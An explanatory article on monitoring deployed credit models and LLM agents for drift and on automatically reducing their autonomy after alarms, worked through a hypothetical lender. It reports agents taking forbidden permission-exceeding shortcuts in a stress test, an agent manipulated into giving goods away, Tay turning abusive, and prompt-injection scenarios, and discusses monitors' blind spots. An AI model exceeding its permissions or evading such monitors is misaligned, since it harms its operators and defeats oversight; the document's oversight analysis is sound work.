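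The gain is plausible because estimating probabilities from sampled text takes many samples. If the probability of one answer moves from 60% to 61%, an operator needs about 19,000 sampled answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level. If the operator can read the probabilities directly and they vary little between calls, a few requests may be enough.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses the harder case of a user who sees only an API's outputs. Its method starts by collecting a baseline and is meant to keep later checks cheap enough for regular use. The paper tests it on models altered by fine-tuning and by pruning (removing some weights), and on live APIs.

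The test's null hypothesis is that the model's parameters are exactly the same as before, so even an improvement can raise an alarm. The lender could run a sensitive test daily and, whenever it raised an alarm, have the agent read the 250 verified payslips to check for harm. Gao and colleagues also suggest testing for harm by replacing the token comparison with an automatic check of whether each output is correct. The test then compares accuracy and may miss changes that leave accuracy the same.

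### Changed behaviour and lost ability

In 2023, researchers disagreed over whether ChatGPT had become less capable. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave GPT-4, then ChatGPT's most capable model, the same tasks in March and June. They reported in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* that its accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%, and that much less of its code ran without editing.

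Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study had mistaken changed behaviour for lost ability. Every number in the test was prime. When they tried composite numbers, the March version called almost everything prime and the June version called almost everything composite, so neither was good at the task. They also pointed out that the June version added formatting marks around its code. The test counted these answers as failures without checking whether the code itself was correct.

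A revised version of the study included composite numbers and still found that accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. It attributed this partly to the June version being less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. The objection therefore undermines the original figures but doesn't rule out a loss of ability in GPT-4. For the lender, behaviour can matter as much as ability, because a formatting change could stop its software from reading the agent's files. Its test set should also include both genuine and forged payslips, since an agent that called every payslip forged would get full marks on a set of forgeries.

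### Baselines for an agent's actions

An agent can write an acceptable summary after doing something it shouldn't have done, so its actions need a baseline too. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) recommends running the same task repeatedly with the same model, settings, tools and initial memory. The differences between these runs show how much variation is normal. The paper warns that a steady overall success rate can hide severe instability on particular tasks.

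The simplest measure is how often the agent uses each tool. Suppose it normally asks 150 of 1,000 daily applicants for a missing document, and one day it asks 200. In a proportion test, that is 4.4 standard errors above the baseline. The lender should count applications instead of tool calls, because calls within a case aren't independent. Otherwise, an agent that gets stuck on one application and repeats a request 500 times would appear to have changed its behaviour across all applications.

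Counts of tool calls can miss changes in their order. An agent that requests credit reports before confirming identities may use each tool as often as before and yet obtain reports on the wrong people. Levenshtein distance measures such changes as the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. Changing "identity, credit, income" to "credit, identity, income" takes two substitutions. The lender can check whether new runs are farther from baseline runs than baseline runs are from one another. But because the lender already knows that identity checks should come before credit requests, counting the cases that violate this order would be simpler and probably more sensitive.

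Richard and colleagues describe a monitor that applies Jensen-Shannon divergence and a rank test to an agent's tool use. In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) propose using Kullback-Leibler divergence to monitor tool calls and transaction outcomes. They calibrate a threshold for each by simulation and correct for running two tests. They leave quantitative evaluation to later work, so the paper provides no evidence of the design's detection rate.

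In their review, Richard and colleagues also propose keeping a frozen copy of the agent with its original memory and giving it a sample of the live inputs. If the live agent and the copy increasingly disagree, accumulated memory is a likely cause. The comparison would miss an update to the provider's model if both agents used that model, so the lender would still need fixed test prompts.

A baseline can also contain harmful behaviour. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses "drift" differently, to mean an agent exceeding its permissions during a task. The researchers tested 13 models on 648 tasks, each with a permitted route and a tempting but forbidden shortcut. The more capable models took a shortcut in roughly 43% to 61% of runs, although 86% of the tasks the researchers analysed had at least one successful run without a violation. These rates come from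 a stress test and don't estimate how often agents exceed their permissions in ordinary use. The rates varied little across repeated runs, so a monitor that detects only change would raise no alarm. The lender also needs fixed rules about which data and tools its agent may use.

### Monitoring stated reasoning

Narayanan and Nagaraj want to detect changes in an agent's reasoning that don't affect its decisions. In their example, an agent keeps approving 73% of credit applications but starts doing so for different reasons, which an applicant might learn to exploit. They monitor the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting.

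A separate model turns each reasoning trace into an embedding, or list of numbers. The average embedding of the approved baseline traces is the centroid g, and that of the latest 100 live traces is p. The drift metric is the cosine distance between them:

D = 1 − (g · p) / (‖g‖ ‖p‖)

It is 0 if the two centroids point in the same direction and grows with the angle between them. Like PSI, it is above zero even without drift, so it needs a threshold. For agents in the highest-risk tier, which have 500 baseline traces, Narayanan and Nagaraj set the threshold with a matched bootstrap:

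1. Draw 500 traces at random from the baseline, allowing repeats, and compute their centroid.
2. Independently draw 100 traces in the same way and compute theirs.
3. Record the cosine distance between the two centroids.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and choose the distance that only 5% of the repetitions exceed.

The naive alternative splits the baseline into two halves of 250 and measures the distance between them. In a simulation, this flagged about 90% of top-tier agents that hadn't drifted, instead of the intended 5%.

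The cause is that the calibration and the real comparison use different sample sizes. The average distance due to chance is proportional to 1/n + 1/m, where n and m are the numbers of traces behind the two centroids. This sum is 0.008 for two halves of 250 traces and 0.012 for the real comparison of 500 with 100, so the average distance for an undrifted agent is about 1.5 times what the half-split calibration assumes. With the 128-number embeddings in the simulation, a 5% threshold is only about 1.2 times the average half-split distance, so most undrifted agents exceed it.

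The error reverses for agents in the lowest-risk tier, which have only 50 baseline traces. Splitting these into halves of 25 gave one agent a threshold of about 0.126 instead of 0.052, which made drift harder to detect. Calibration should use the same sample sizes that the monitor will use in operation.

With the matched bootstrap, the monitor flagged all seven agents that the researchers had made drift and none of the ten they had left alone. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the embeddings were synthetic vectors, so no language model wrote any reasoning, and the inserted drift was large enough to put every affected agent at more than three times its threshold. Even at exactly the intended false-alarm rates, ten undrifted agents would produce no false alarms about 55% of the time.

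In real traces, the centroid may move even if the agent's reasoning is unchanged. For example, if more applicants have short credit histories, the agent will write about short histories more often. Running the agent on fixed test applications would distinguish a change in the applicants from a change in its reasoning. The centroid also doesn't move when changes cancel out, such as when half the traces move in one direction and half in the opposite direction. A new model version can make the old baseline meaningless, so Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend an agent until they had built a new baseline.

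An agent's stated reasoning may also not reflect the computation that produced its decision. Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge this and treat a large shift in the traces as a reason for review. A steady metric doesn't establish that the agent still decides for the same reasons.

### Simulated and reported drift in agents

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) examines long runs using 847 simulated workflows in which several agents worked together on business automation, financial analysis or compliance. The study combined 12 measures, including tool choice, tool order and agreement between agents, into a stability index from 0 to 1. The first 20 interactions of each workflow served as its baseline, and later windows contained 50 interactions each.

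The index fell below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions. Drifted workflows completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones, and needed human intervention about three times as often.

These results are projections from a simulator in which Rath modelled the behaviour of language models. The simulation's own settings defined the correct answers, so the results depend on how the simulator makes agents deteriorate. The rate of human intervention is also one of the 12 measures in the index, so workflows with low scores would tend to need more intervention partly because Rath sorted them by that index. The design may also partly explain the early onset, since the first full window after the baseline ends at interaction 70. Marín and Chaudhary nevertheless cite the median of 73 under the heading "Anchoring to observed data".

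The index would be a poor alarm by itself. Tool order makes up a twelfth of it, so if tool order changed completely while everything else stayed perfectly stable, the index would fall only from 1 to 0.92. Rath's alarm would not go off, because it requires three consecutive windows below 0.75. The lender would do better to monitor the few actions that could cause harm and use the other measures to investigate.

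Evidence from real deployments consists mostly of individual incidents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure. It assigns 56 (8%) to accumulated behavioural drift, in which an agent moves away from its intended role or its user's current wishes over repeated interaction. In 43 of these incidents, a person took part in each of the agent's contributions, and in the other 13 the agent led the work.

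One of the 13 was an agent based on the language model Claude that ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers repeatedly persuaded it to cut prices and give goods away until the business went broke. A simple chart of its average selling price would probably have revealed the trend. Another case was Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which began producing racist and abusive messages within sixteen hours of its release as it adapted to what users sent it.

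The 8% doesn't measure how often agents drift, because the databases contain incidents that attracted public attention, an incident can belong to several categories, and nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble. Wang and colleagues also checked 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had passed over and found that 23 met their criteria, which suggests the search missed about 230 cases in all. Their definition compares an agent with its intended role, so it doesn't require a measured baseline.

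### What an agent's own record can't certify

Suppose the lender stored everything its agent read, wrote and did. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, argue that even a complete record may be insufficient to certify that an agent has kept to its goal. They define goal drift as a difference between the goal that the agent is effectively pursuing in its environment and the goal that an authorised person or institution set. Their proof has two premises:

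- Two possible runs have identical internal records, but goal drift is present in only one.
- The monitor reads only that record.

The monitor receives the same input from both runs, so it must give the same verdict on both and is wrong about one of them. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help. Li and colleagues illustrate the first premise with a coding agent that must update a particular service but can reach it only through an alias. If the alias secretly leads to another service that returns identical responses, the record matches that of a correct run, but the agent updates the wrong service.

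The argument resembles the earlier one about the limit on estimating accuracy without outcomes. The proof is sound, but how much it matters in practice depends on its first premise. Li and colleagues say that operators must establish whether such a pair of runs is possible in each deployment. The coding agent's mistake could not be detected from the record whatever it was called, though one could object that "goal drift" is an odd name for it because nothing inside the agent has changed.

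Information from outside the record can remove the ambiguity. In the example, an authenticated identity for the service would distinguish the two runs, so software could do the checking. Li and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it will keep a fixed goal forever. The proof doesn't rule out checks over a limited period or on a restricted class of systems.

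They also calculate how far apart outside checks can be. If each step is correct with probability at least p, given that the earlier ones were, then L steps in a row are all correct with probability at least pᴸ. If the lender's agent gets at least 99% of steps right and the lender wants at least a 90% chance of no errors between checks, the lender should check the agent's work every ten steps. The lender would need evidence that the 99% figure holds, including late in long runs, when accumulated errors may make new ones more likely.

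Statistical monitoring remains useful because it can detect that an agent's actions differ from a baseline, with error rates the operator has measured, and it doesn't have to be right about every possible run. Li and colleagues add that reference labels and suitable sampling can support guarantees about narrower kinds of drift. For example, the lender's staff could check a random sample of files against information obtained directly from employers, which could reveal errors that don't appear in the agent's own logs.

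## Reducing autonomy automatically after an alarm

If an alarm comes on a Friday evening and nobody acts until Monday, the lender's model approves another 1,200 loans over the weekend. An automatic restriction lowers the model's autonomy level at once, before anyone has established whether the alarm is real. Most designs for this are proposals, a few of them tested in simulation, and there is very little field evidence on how well they work.

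### Levels of autonomy

Switching the model off completely would leave the lender with 600 applications a day that its staff can't decide, so the lender needs some levels of autonomy between full and none.

| Level | What changes technically | Undecided applications |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation | Nothing | The model decides them |
| Clear cases only | Two cut-offs replace one, and cases between them go to staff | Those between the cut-offs join the staff queue |
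| Model recommends, a person decides | The lending system requires a staff member's sign-off | All wait for sign-off |
| Earlier version or simple rule | The system sends applications to a different model or a short list of conditions | The fallback assesses them from the beginning |
| Stop | The system issues no decisions | All wait |

None of these levels cancels an approval that the lender has already sent, which it may be legally bound to honour.

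*Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) argues that when PSI or a KS test raises an alarm, the system should automatically switch to something like the second level and immediately send more cases to people, since changing a threshold takes milliseconds and retraining takes days. The lender could set its two cut-offs so that 400 applications a day fall between them. If its borrowers fall into the same five equal risk grades as before, the model would still approve the 360 in the three safest grades, which default at 1%, 2% and 4%, and decline the 240 riskiest applicants. Staff would decide the 240 applications in the two riskier grades and the 160 that narrowly missed approval.

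If higher borrowing costs then raised every grade's default rate by 60%, the overall rate without a restriction would be 8%, but only 3.7% of the automatically approved borrowers would default. The restriction works because the model still ranks borrowers correctly. If forged payslips instead made bad risks look safe, the extra defaults would be in the safest grades, and the model would keep approving those borrowers.

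Requiring a person's decision has a different weakness, which is that people who oversee a system that is usually right tend to stop checking it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites older research which found that this happens to experts as well as novices and that training does little to prevent it. If the lender's staff accept every recommendation, the restriction delays the model's errors without correcting them. Staff could instead record their own decision before they see the model's recommendation, though this would probably take longer.

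Going back to an earlier version of the model helps if an update caused the problem. It doesn't help if borrowing costs have risen, because both versions were trained on data from years when borrowing was cheaper. If the payroll feed is broken, both versions receive the same wrong incomes. The lender should therefore prepare more than one fallback, including a simple rule that doesn't use income from the feed.

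### Work that an agent has already begun

The credit model scores an application in moments, so stopping it leaves almost no work unfinished. The lender's agent, however, may have already read a payslip, requested a credit report and messaged the applicant before the alarm. Stopping it then leaves an incomplete file, but letting it finish may add more errors.

*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) describes a recovery system that looks for the first step at which the agent left its task and for any later "writes", meaning actions that changed something outside the agent. If there are no such writes, the system returns the agent to the step before the drift. If a write is irreversible or unrelated to the task, the system refers the case to a person. In both cases, it produces a short report on what happened.

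The lender can easily correct a wrong figure in a draft summary, but a message asking the wrong person for bank statements is harder to undo, so a member of staff would have to deal with it. In this system, a language model decides which errors need staff. The lender could reduce the risk of a second error by marking each tool as reversible or irreversible in advance.

### The restriction rule as a state machine

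A state machine consists of a list of states and a rule that gives the next state for each current state and input. The lender's states are its autonomy levels. Its rule needs three main inputs:

- Size is how far the measurement is beyond its threshold.
- Persistence is how many windows in a row have been beyond it.
- Potential harm is what a wrong decision would cost, and whether anyone could reverse it.

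*Assured autonomy* (2025) proposes three increasingly strict restrictions based on similar inputs. When a measurement crosses a hard threshold, the system narrows the range of permitted actions. If the breach persists, the system returns to a conservative policy. If the risk stays high, a person must authorise each action.

The lender's version might look like this. The figure of 259 defaults a week is the threshold that it found by replaying past data.

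| Current level | Input | Next level | Time limit for a human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | One week above 259 defaults | Clear cases only | Five working days |
| Clear cases only | A second week in a row above 259 | Model recommends, a person decides | Five working days |
| Any less restricted level | Payroll data fail a check | Simple rule without income data | One working day |
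| Any | Serious harm that the lender can't reverse, or no usable fallback | Stop | Same day |
| Any restricted level | The time limit passes without a decision | Next stricter level | A new limit starts |

When outcomes arrive late, an alarm can persist even if the restriction is working. With a label delay of 90 days, a restriction can't lower the default count for about 13 weeks. If the lender moved down one level after every bad week, it would stop lending within four weeks, before any loan made under the restriction had an outcome. The rules in the table prevent this by allowing only two reductions in autonomy based on the default count. After that, the lender should wait for results from the restricted period or use a faster signal, such as missed first payments.

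Time limits matter because a restriction that nobody reviews could last indefinitely. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) estimates how long a system can run unattended by modeling its quality as a random path with a steady downward trend. The average time to reach a minimum is the distance to that minimum divided by the rate of decline. If the lender's default rate rose by a quarter of a percentage point a week, it would take eight weeks on average to go from 5% to 7%. Eight weeks would be a risky limit, because in this model more than half of the paths reach the minimum sooner than average. It is also shorter than the lender's label delay, so defaults alone would reveal the problem too late.

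When a limit expires, the system should become more restricted. Narayanan and Nagaraj score an agent's autonomy on a five-step scale, whose second step lets an action go ahead after a timeout unless a person intervenes. That may be reasonable in normal operation, but after an alarm, a lack of objections may mean only that nobody has looked at the action.

The rule must also cover missing measurements. If the weekly default count doesn't arrive, the lender shouldn't treat this as a week without an alarm.

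The lender should log each change of autonomy level, along with the measurement, the window, the threshold, the model version, the levels before and after, and the applications affected. Narayanan and Nagaraj recommend recording every agent action in an append-only log that nobody can alter unnoticed and that risk staff can read without going through the business team. The lender should also log alarms that led to no restriction, so that it can replay its records to find out what a different rule would have done.

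### Different thresholds for entering and leaving

With a single threshold, a system near it would keep switching between autonomy levels. Suppose defaults rise to an average of 259 a week and stay there, with a standard deviation of 21. Each week then has an even chance of being above the threshold, so the model would gain or lose autonomy about 25 times a year. Staff would have to reorganise their work each time, although nothing about the borrowers had changed.

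The remedy is hysteresis, which means making a restriction harder to leave than to enter. Suppose the restriction begins when weekly defaults rise above 259 but ends only when they fall below 231, which is one standard deviation above the normal 210. While the average stays at 259, only about 9% of weeks are below 231, and the number of times the restriction starts or ends drops to about eight a year. If the lender requires two weeks in a row below 231, the restriction lasts more than two years on average at that level of defaults. Once defaults return to an average of 210 a week, it ends after only about 2.6 weeks on average.

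With the model restricted to clear cases, 3.7% of automatically approved borrowers default, although 8% would default at full autonomy. If the lender compared 3.7% with its usual limit, it would lift the restriction and the losses would return. It should compare 3.7% with 2.3%, the normal default rate for those three grades. The lender can restore autonomy only after the default rate passes this test and the investigation into the cause is finished.

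### MI9

*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) presents a graduated design for AI agents, developed in the model-risk department of the bank Barclays. MI9 compares the frequency and order of an agent's actions with a baseline for its current goal. Because each goal has its own baseline, an agent that moves from checking identities to requesting documents doesn't appear to have drifted.

A deviation counts as a risk factor, not as a violation. MI9 combines it with the results of permission checks and with the agent's risk tier, which depends on how independently the agent acts, how much it adapts and how much it remembers. It then applies one of four restrictions:

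1. Closer monitoring leaves the agent at work but records more of its activity and requires a person's approval for high-risk decisions.
2. A block on new plans lets the agent finish its current task but not start another or change its goal until someone has reviewed it.
3. Tool restriction removes some of the agent's tools or makes them read-only.
4. Isolation moves the agent to a controlled environment where its tools return simulated responses.

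Under the second restriction, the lender's agent would finish the file it had open. Under the third, it could read payslips but not send messages. Under the fourth, staff could observe its behaviour safely, but real applications would have to be processed another way. Wang and colleagues keep termination as a last resort because stopping a trading agent mid-trade could expose the bank to price changes.

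The paper leaves each organisation to set its own thresholds. In its example, a trading agent is monitored more closely when its behaviour is more than two standard deviations from its strategy, has its tools restricted when it accesses an unauthorised financial instrument, and is isolated when a position exceeds 150% of its limit. Only the mildest response depends on drift, which is sensible because about 5% of normally distributed measurements fall more than two standard deviations from the average by chance.

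MI9 also uses small state machines to check sequences of events against rules, such as a rule that a manager must approve a bank transfer within 60 seconds. Wang and colleagues claim that late records can make these machines miss violations but never report false ones. Their example seems to contradict this, because if the manager approves in time but the record arrives too late, the machine will report a missing approval.

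### What the MI9 evaluation measured

Wang and colleagues report that MI9 detected 99.81% of violations across 1,033 scenarios. Two existing monitoring tools, each paired with a policy checker, detected 93.98% and 68.52%. But the test used no working agents. Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the scenarios and simulated records of agents' actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the governance logs, which record how each monitoring system responded, and Gemini 2.5 Flash calculated the scores from those logs.

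The experiment, as described, measured a language model's account of how MI9 would respond. It didn't run MI9's rules on the agents' records, although those rules don't need a language model in normal use. If the model was given a description of MI9 as the more complete system, it could have written more complete logs for MI9. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the framework still needs testing in live systems.

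The scenarios also provide little evidence about drift, because none of the listed categories is gradual drift. Of the 1,033 scenarios, 362 contained no attack, and most of the others involved deliberate attacks such as prompt injection, in which hidden instructions mislead an agent. MI9 stopped only about 58% of violations before they were complete, and for automatic restriction this share matters more than the detection rate.

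The paper gives a false-positive rate of 0.0121%, but it divides false alarms by all alarms instead of by harmless cases, which can give a very different figure. Suppose a test set has 900 harmful weeks and 100 harmless ones, and a monitor raises alarms in all the harmful weeks and in ten harmless ones. Then 1.1% of its alarms are false, but its false-positive rate is 10%.

The reported figure may even mean that none of the 362 harmless scenarios produced an alarm. If it is an average over scenarios, as the detection rate is, and includes the harmless ones, one alarm in one harmless scenario would have raised it to about 0.1%. Zero alarms in 362 scenarios would still be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 0.8%. If the lender checked 1,000 harmless applications a day, that could mean eight false alarms daily.

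### Review first, then quarantine

Narayanan and Nagaraj use two stages instead of four. Their monitor measures how far an agent's written reasoning has moved from its baseline. If the distance is between 1 and 1.5 times the threshold, the system flags the agent but keeps it running while a person reads a random sample of its recent reasoning. If the distance exceeds 1.5 times the threshold, the system quarantines the agent. It also quarantines an agent if the flag lasts longer than two days in the highest-risk tier, five days in the middle tier or 14 days in the lowest. A quarantined agent can return only after full revalidation.

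The two stages separate the decision to review an agent from the decision to stop it. Reviews take little enough effort that staff can handle most false alarms this way. The burden could still be considerable for the lender, because the monitor works on 100 reasoning traces at a time and the agent handles 1,000 applications a day, which makes ten separate windows. At a 5% false-alarm rate for the highest tier, chance alone would trigger a review every two days on average. If staff missed the deadline for one of these reviews, a healthy agent could be quarantined.

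The rate of direct false quarantines depends on how many independent directions the reasoning traces vary in. The synthetic traces in Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation varied in many, so chance would almost never produce a distance of 1.5 times the threshold. If real traces varied in only about ten, roughly 0.2% of windows would exceed that distance by chance, and a false alarm would quarantine the lender's agent about every six weeks. The factor of 1.5 therefore needs to be calibrated on real traces, as the threshold does.

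A change to the underlying language model leads to suspension without a review stage, with no exceptions in the top two tiers. The system checks for a new version every hour in the highest tier but once a week in the lowest, so a low-risk agent could run on a changed model for several days. These checks would also miss a change that the provider made without altering the version number, which is one reason to keep sending fixed test prompts. The lender can shorten the suspension by validating a new version before switching to it.

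### When other agents depend on the restricted one

Quarantine can spread from a failed agent to the agents that depend on it. Narayanan and Nagaraj draw the agents as a graph, with an arrow from each agent to every agent that uses its output. If an agent fails, their rule blocks every agent that can be reached from it by following the arrows, however many steps away. They prove that the rule blocks exactly these dependents, which follows almost directly from the definition. But the rule can't block an agent whose dependence nobody has recorded in the graph.

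The researchers tested the rule on a simulated bank with 17 agents. One agent, which coordinated trades, failed its behavioural test, and the rule blocked six others while ten continued to work. The researchers forced this failure, so no drift alarm triggered it. They added drift to the six blocked agents as well as the failed one. The simulation therefore doesn't show that drift in one agent would reach the others, or that a monitor would detect it in time.

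The six blocked agents include one that monitors position limits, one that calculates exposure to trading partners and one that sends alerts when a limit is exceeded. The rule would therefore turn off several of the bank's safeguards just after its trading agent had failed. The alert agent also received data from a healthy source, but one contaminated source was enough to block it. Wang and colleagues warn that blocking a risk-oversight agent could disrupt supervision of a whole trading desk.

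A false alarm in one agent also makes the agents downstream of it unavailable. The bank's report-formatting agent has six agents upstream. If the formatter and those six each had an independent 1% chance of a false quarantine in any week, the formatter would be unavailable in about 7% of weeks.

Blocking every dependent makes sense when the dependents can't check what they receive and would use it for something irreversible, such as sending money. It is excessive when a dependent has another source, can check the input or only displays information. In those cases, the system could mark the suspect input as unavailable and lower the dependent's autonomy by one level. For example, if the lender quarantined the agent that reads payslips, the credit model could continue with incomes that staff had entered by hand. Decisions that relied on the agent's recent work would still need review, because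 a block only affects future work.

### RiskGate and Simplex

RiskGate, the system that Marín and Chaudhary proposed in April 2026, can tighten an agent's limits automatically but mostly leaves loosening to people. Write u for its current set of thresholds. At each step, its controller may choose only from

{u′ : u′ ≤ u} ∪ {stop}

After an alarm, the system can keep every threshold where it is, lower one or more of them, or stop the agent, but it can't loosen a threshold. Marín and Chaudhary give two reasons for this restriction. If a system could relax its own limits, an attacker might trigger that change. And a person can release a wrongly blocked payment, whereas the bank may never recover a fraudulent one. The restriction isn't complete, because a separate component that learns from past errors can gradually choose a less strict drift threshold.

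The paper proves that the controller always has a permitted action. As the paper acknowledges, this is a weak result, because stopping is always permitted. The proof doesn't show that the agent can keep working safely.

The effects of false alarms also add up under a one-way rule. Suppose the lender monitored three measures, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm per week, and lowered the autonomy level by one step after each alarm. If nobody raised it again, the model would go from full automation to a complete stop in about two and a half years, even without any drift.

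Marín and Chaudhary work through a hypothetical case in which an agent pre-approves loans. Over 500 applications, the share of a minority group's applications that are blocked rises steadily from 12% to 38%, while the share for everyone else stays at 12%. RiskGate intervenes after 300 applications, when the gap is 15.6 percentage points. A conventional significance test would have needed another 108 applications. These results are calculated from assumed numbers, and the 108-application lead also depends on the target for the gap that triggered the intervention, which the paper doesn't give.

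The same example shows a weakness in RiskGate's forecasts. The system averages safety, fairness and stability into one index and estimates when that index will reach zero. After 300 applications it predicted another 1,219, but the gap would have passed its limit of 25 points in only 181, because the two healthy measures offset the failing one in the average. Marín and Chaudhary call this kind of error conservative, but overestimating the time left is more dangerous than underestimating it. The intervention is also hard to reconcile with the rule that RiskGate can only tighten, because it increased the penalty for wrongly blocking people, which would normally favour looser thresholds.

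Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex design in the 1990s for physical control systems. It pairs a complex controller, which performs well but is hard to verify, with a simple one that engineers have proved safe. A separate module monitors the machine's state and switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller can't recover it. If the machine balances a pole, for example, the module must switch before the pole leans too far for the simple controller to bring it back upright.

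The Simplex switch needs measurements of the machine's state and a physical model accurate enough to calculate which states are recoverable. It doesn't need to detect drift or find its cause. RiskGate relies on statistical signs of trouble and has no verified second controller, so people have to take over after a stop.

Simplex is a better example for the lender to follow when restricting an agent's actions than when choosing a fallback credit model. No equation describes how borrowers will behave in a recession, so the lender can't prove that a simple lending rule will keep defaults below 7%. It can make much firmer guarantees about an agent's permissions. If the agent's account has read-only access, for instance, the agent can't issue a loan through that account, whatever its reasoning.

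### Use in production

Published accounts of live systems that lose autonomy automatically because of statistical drift are hard to find. Companies may use rules that reduce autonomy in this way without describing them, but nobody can yet estimate from public evidence how often the rules work or how often they restrict a healthy system.

The documented practices come close to combining a drift alarm with an automatic reduction in autonomy, but none does both. Uber monitors its live models for drift in their inputs and for changes in their scores and calibration. Problems can trigger alerts automatically and, in high-risk cases, block the promotion of a model until staff resolve them. Blocking promotion keeps a doubtful model from advancing but does not reduce the autonomy of a model already making decisions.

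At least one deployed agent already loses autonomy automatically, though the trigger is blocked actions rather than a drift alarm. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a coding agent that normally works without asking for permission at each step. A classifier checks every action and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If the agent can't make progress after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user for approval.

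This is a working state machine with a persistence rule, but it counts blocked actions and doesn't compare behaviour with a baseline. The two limits also behave differently in long sessions. If the classifier wrongly blocked 1% of harmless actions at random, three blocks in a row would be extremely rare, but twenty would accumulate after about 2,000 actions. An operator copying the design might prefer to limit the share of recent actions that the classifier blocks, so that session length alone wouldn't trigger a restriction.

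## Weighing restriction against continued operation

When harmful drift is rare, most alarms are false, so a lender that restricted its model after every alarm would usually be restricting a healthy one. Restriction is worth its cost when

p × H > C

Here p is the probability that the drift is real and harmful, H is the daily harm that restriction would avert in that case, and C is the daily cost of restriction, which the lender incurs whether or not the drift is real. If 14% of alarms are real, as with the weekly test described earlier, H must exceed about seven times C for restriction to be worthwhile. If the alarm repeats in a second week and p rises to 72%, H need only exceed 1.4 times C. The hard part of applying this expected-value rule is estimating p, H and C.

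Suppose a default costs the lender $4,000 and a repaid loan earns it $300. On a normal day, 570 repaid loans earn $171,000 and 30 defaults cost $120,000, leaving a profit of $51,000. If drift raises the default rate to 8%, the lender instead loses $26,400 a day, so the drift costs it $77,400 a day. Stopping all lending would avoid that cost but give up the normal $51,000 profit, so stopping makes sense only if the probability of drift, p, is above about 66%.

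The lender could instead send the 400 riskiest cases to staff, who know that borrowing costs have risen and can allow for it. Suppose this costs $6,000 a day and averts half the harm. It is worthwhile if p is above about 16%, so the 14% implied by a single alarm is slightly too low. At 72%, both restrictions are worthwhile, but the milder one saves about $21,900 a day after costs and the stop only $4,700. The milder one remains better even if the lender is certain that the drift is real.

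An alarm about defaults concerns loans that are already 90 days old. Restriction can't undo the loans approved since then, so H includes only future harm, and p must be the probability that the drift is continuing. If one real drift in three has ended by the time of the alarm, p falls from 14% to 9%, and H must exceed about 11 times C to justify restriction. Other evidence can raise p. If missed first payments have also increased, and such an increase is five times as likely with real drift as without it, p rises from 14% to about 45%, which justifies the milder restriction but not a stop.

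### Reversibility and severity

Harm that the lender can repair later counts for less. Suppose the model begins to refuse 50 good applicants a day, who would have earned the lender $15,000. If half of them accept when the lender invites them back, the lasting loss is $7,500. A restriction that costs $6,000 and prevents these refusals is then worthwhile only if the probability that they are happening is above 80%. If none of the applicants came back, the threshold would be 40%. The lender can't undo a bad loan this way once it has paid out the money.

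Severe harm can justify restriction at a very low probability. For example, if the lender's agent were sending applicants' bank statements to strangers, it could do $1 million of harm a day. Having staff send the messages instead might cost $2,000 a day, so the lender should take away the agent's permission to send them even if p is only 0.2%. But if the harm H is smaller than the cost of restriction C, restriction isn't worthwhile even when the drift is certain, and the lender should repair the model while it runs.

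These calculations give the wrong answer if the lender counts only its own losses. The fall in group B's approval rate from 52% to 48% costs the lender at most eight good loans a day, or $2,400, so it would never restrict the model on that basis. The refused applicants lose much more, and the law may treat the refusals as discrimination. H has to include harm to other people, even though that harm is harder to price.

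### When staff can't keep up

If all 1,000 daily applications go to staff who can decide only 400 a day, the queue grows by 600 a day and reaches 3,000 after five days. Even if the model then resumes deciding new applications, staff need another 7.5 days, working full-time on the queue, to clear it. If they handle applications in order of arrival, someone who applies at the end of the first day waits 1.5 days, and someone who applies at the end of the fifth waits 7.5. C therefore rises as the restriction continues. The repaired model could clear the queue in moments, but only if the lender is willing to let it decide cases that were previously withheld from it.

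A long queue can also change who borrows. Applicants with good credit can easily find another lender, so they will probably leave first. Those who remain may be riskier than usual, and a monitor could detect this as further drift.

Sending only the riskiest cases to staff avoids most of the queue. In the earlier five-grade example, the 240 borrowers in the two riskiest grades account for 72% of the defaults. Reviewing them takes 60% of the staff's time, and the other 760 applicants get an answer the same day. If staff instead reviewed every application in order of arrival, they would reach 40% of them each day, including many that the model would have decided correctly. Selective review works only while the model still ranks applicants properly.

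The lender shouldn't schedule all 400 reviews its staff can do in a day. If one of its ten reviewers is ill, 40 cases are added to the queue, and they stay there because every later day is also full. Sending 360 cases a day leaves time for 40 more reviews, which can cover an absence or the 36 daily audit reviews that help establish whether the alarm was real.

### The sepsis alerts at Michigan

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital turned off alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial model that estimates a patient's risk of developing sepsis within six hours. The hospital had admitted its first Covid-19 patient three to four weeks earlier, and its nurses were reporting too many alerts. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hospital's clinical AI committee decided to take the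 model out of use. People noticed the problem and acted on it, with no automatic restriction involved.

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later counted the model's alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. They lined up the hospitals by the week of the first Covid-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

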